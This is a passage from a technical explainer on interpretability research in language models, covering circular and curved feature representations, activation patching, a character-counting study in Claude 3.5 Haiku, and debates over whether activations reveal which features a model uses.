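Suppose an activation carries a feature x along two orthogonal directions, u₁ and u₂. If the value along each is always x, the activation contains x·u₁ + x·u₂, which is √2·x times the unit vector (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The feature then varies along a single direction, so the activations alone don't show whether the model uses it as one copy or two. That depends on which directions later components read. If one head reads u₁ and another reads u₂, a patch along u₁ changes only what the first head reads, while a patch along (u₁ + u₂)/√2 changes what both read.

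Copies at different token positions are easier to tell apart, because a patch at one token leaves the copies at other tokens unchanged. The researcher should patch each copy alone and then all of them together. If any one copy is enough to preserve the original answer, patching them one at a time may have no effect, while patching them all changes the answer.

### Features that need several dimensions

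*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in a set. It calls a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if, after a rotation and a shift, its coordinates split into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might meet the first condition, and coordinates for two dog breeds could meet the second, since a word that names one breed does not name the other. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a horizontal value of 1 forces the vertical value to be 0.

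Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two measures. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates over all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of inputs on which some projection of the feature is close to zero. To find candidates, they grouped sparse-autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century. Their interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that these models use such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

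When a feature lies on a circle, patching along one direction fails in a recognisable way. If the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle and v is the direction from its centre to Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along v, so patching from a Tuesday run into a Sunday run changes nothing. Patching from a Thursday run into a Monday run moves the activation to a point halfway between Thursday and Friday.

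Two values of a feature are not enough to reveal a curve, because a straight line joins any two points. If the position signal in the IOI experiments encodes a distance, as Wang and colleagues suspected, patching between two name orders would give the same results whether the possible distances lie on a line or a curve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested features with more values. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along this curve or along the straight line between two averages, 50 per path.

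The model's answers moved through neighbouring days in order along the curve. Along the line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Questions about months, letters and ages gave similar results. Distances between the model's output distributions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 with distances along the activation curve, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances.

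The curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate day, so it is unsurprising that the model names those days. The result is good evidence against a single line, but it does not show that any later component uses the curve's shape. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related distortion for predictions that follow a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while following the curve kept their spread nearly constant.

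Some continuous features lie close to a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the activations for outdoor temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B as a line and those for colours as a curved surface.

### Features spread over several places

Suppose an answer depends on i + j, and the model stores i at one token and j at another until a later attention head adds them. Before that head, no single token stores the sum. If i and j are independent and vary equally, a linear probe at the first token can explain at most half of the sum's variance. Patching either token shifts the answer part of the way, and patching both shifts it fully.

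A joint patch would also succeed if the model used i and j separately and never computed their sum. To test for the sum, the researcher can replace i = 2 and j = 5 with i = 4 and j = 3. If the model uses only the sum, the answer should stay the same.

A feature can also be spread over layers. If heads in layers 7 and 9 each write part of it, a head in layer 8 can read only the part from layer 7, while a head in layer 10 can read both. A direction found just after layer 7 would carry only part of the feature.

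### How a language model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a feature that a linear probe reads almost perfectly but that the model represents as a curve. They examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text only as tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

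#### The curve

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. This fit doesn't establish that the count occupies a single direction, because a curve can give the same result. On a helix with coordinates (cos t, sin t, t), a linear regression predicts t perfectly from the third coordinate, even though the first two also vary with t.

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A sparse dictionary gave a compatible description, with ten learned features for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two or three features were active together, and their relative strengths indicate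 a position on the curve between them.

#### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace by setting the activation's component in it to zero at one early layer. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

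Comparing kinds of next token is a more informative control than the random subspaces, because general damage to the activation should have affected other predictions too. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the directions for one feature may overlap with those for many others. They consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share its subspace.

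They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at c characters, the new activation is

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower than the last token's. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the model's prediction of a line break.

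Each of these swaps moves the activation in a straight line, but the line's direction depends on c. A researcher who compared only two counts could therefore find a direction that works for them and wrongly conclude that it represents the count in general. The swaps changed several tokens and layers together, so they do not show which ones mattered. They also replaced every direction in the six-dimensional subspace, so they do not show that the model needs all six dimensions.

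#### How attention heads use the curve

Evidence that the shape matters comes from *boundary heads*, which compare the count with the line width. The model represents the width on a similar curve at line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width, then passed the probes' directions through the heads' query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths were the most similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the directions passed through a boundary head's matrices, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

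The head in effect rotates one curve relative to the other, so that it attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. It couldn't do this if the count and the width each lay on a straight line, because the dot product would then be proportional to count times width, which keeps rising with both.

A circle gives a simplified picture of how a curve solves the problem. Suppose each character corresponds to 2° and the head rotates the count by a further 10°, or five characters. The score is then the cosine of the remaining angle between the count and the width.

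| Characters so far | Line width | Score with two lines | Score with a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 42 | 50 | 2,100 | 0.99 |
| 42 | 150 | 6,300 | −0.90 |

With lines, the score is highest for the text with the most room left, whereas with a circle it peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width.

The model combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates them. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a ROC-AUC of 0.91.

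A curve also helps keep 150 counts distinct, because vectors on a curve in several dimensions can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. On a line with equal steps, the largest count would need a vector 150 times as long as the smallest, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart.

#### How the model builds the count

Several attention heads produce the character count together. Five important heads in layer 0 each write along nearly one direction, and only their sum is curved. These heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in layer 1 refine the estimate. The R² for the count was 0.93 with the five layer 0 heads and 0.97 with 11 heads from both layers. A patch after layer 0 would therefore change only a rough estimate of the count.

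This account also led to a successful prediction about new inputs. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example drew these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects, and the strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

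The study supports its claim with evidence from decoding, removal, replacement, the weights of the reading heads, the outputs of the writing heads and new inputs. The replacement experiments are narrower than the rest because they use only one example sentence. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried one-dimensional probes and patching, with little success. They did not yet know to separate the character count from the line width, or that they would find the width at line-break tokens. Even an accurate one-dimensional probe would not have revealed the rotation the heads use to compare the two quantities.

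### Do activations show which features a model uses?

A curve in the activations may come from the data and play no part in the model's computation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this point as part of a broader argument in its 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. Methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

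In one of the post's examples, a model receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve in the data, but it processes them as if they were unrelated. An analysis of its activations would find the curve, even though the model doesn't use it.

As another example, suppose a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features would still tend to learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because this requires one active feature per object instead of two. Separate colour and shape features would describe the same activations, but the autoencoder's training favours the sparser description regardless of how the model uses the activations.

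The post also describes an MLP layer with ten hidden units that approximates x². Only one direction in the layer's activation space affects the rest of the model. The output weights determine that direction, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the others. A commenter who ran the experiment found that the second principal component was fairly close to x², but agreed that the components did not explain the network well.

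Another commenter pointed out that gradients solve this example. The output is w·h, where w is the vector of output weights, so its gradient with respect to the activation h is w on every input. Apollo Research accepts this, and the post recommends using gradients, activations from several layers, or the weights as additional information. The gradient solution therefore uses more than the activations.

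A third commenter called the examples good criticisms that "don't justify the title", because a layer's activations contain everything the later layers need from it and so are still a sensible place to start. This is a fair objection to the word "doomed", but it doesn't refute the central argument, because the information in the activations does not determine how the model divides it into features.

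The argument applies less to the character-counting study, which found the curve in the activations and then checked how the heads' weights transform it. It also doesn't apply directly to directions found with DAS, which uses the model's outputs. But using the outputs can introduce a different error, as the dormant directions in MLP layers show.

### When are the directions unique?

Part of the ambiguity is mathematical. Let the columns of a matrix D be feature directions and let f be the list of feature values, so that h = Df. For any invertible matrix M,

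h = Df = (DM⁻¹)(Mf)

The directions in DM⁻¹ with the values Mf explain every activation as well as the directions in D with the values f. Choosing between these descriptions requires further assumptions. For example, if two features are rarely active together, most activations lie along one of two lines, and the directions of those lines are reasonable choices for the feature directions.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove when such assumptions are enough for networks trained to classify inputs. They assume that the scores for the true labels are a linear function W*z of hidden variables z, and that the network reads its activation h through a matrix U. If h has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W*, every optimal network satisfies

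h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0

The part that affects the output is therefore linear in the variables. However, A may mix them, so individual directions need not match individual variables. The part that U removes, ν(z), can be any function, including one that varies strongly with a feature. If h has fewer dimensions than the rank of W*, the best representation is generally non-linear. In simulations with a rank of eight, non-linear networks did better than linear ones when h had fewer than eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

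Zhou and Klindt recover individual variables in two special cases. In the first, there are as many neurons as variables, activations cannot be negative, and the network keeps them as small as possible. With further assumptions about the data, each neuron then represents one variable. In the second, at most k variables are nonzero at once, and A maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two different values of z then cannot give the same Az, because A would have to map their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero.

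Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show why the limit on k matters. If only one variable is active at a time, you can tell which one from the activation. If two can be active, the activation can be ambiguous. Setting the first two variables to 1 gives the same activation as setting the third to −1, because the three directions add up to zero.

These results do not settle whether v is the unique direction for name order. They apply to optimal classifiers with a linear readout, but the position signal is in the middle of a language model. The sparse result also requires removing ν(z) first, which a researcher cannot do from the activations alone. Good reconstruction cannot replace these missing assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common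 evaluations.

### Dividing the space without labels

Some researchers look for subspaces instead of single directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activations into local regions and reports that steering with the regions' centres matched the intended concepts better than steering with sparse-autoencoder features.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* rotates the activation space and divides it into orthogonal subspaces. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace, and merges subspaces that share too much information. The idea is that mutually exclusive values, such as different identities of the previous token, should share a subspace.

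The method finds subspaces using only activations, so Apollo Research's argument applies to it, but the study also tested the subspaces with patches. Five tests in GPT-2 Small used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was. The coefficient is 0 if the effect is spread evenly across subspaces and approaches 1 if one subspace accounts for all of it. It averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones.

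The method also found separate subspaces for two sources of an answer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned in training, patching one subspace disrupted the model's use of the learned fact, while patching another disrupted its use of the prompt. The division was less clean after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, where five of the 11 subspaces carried overlapping information about the last few tokens and two had no clear interpretation.

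In a test of the position signal in IOI after layer 8, patching one 32-dimensional subspace changed the logit difference by 2.31, compared with 0.78 and 0.30 for the next two. The signal is therefore concentrated in one subspace, though others may carry some of it. Activations within the main subspace nearly all point in a similar direction and differ mostly in length, as they would if a single direction carried the signal. But they are especially long at tokens that mark the end of a text, so the subspace probably carries more than the order of two names.
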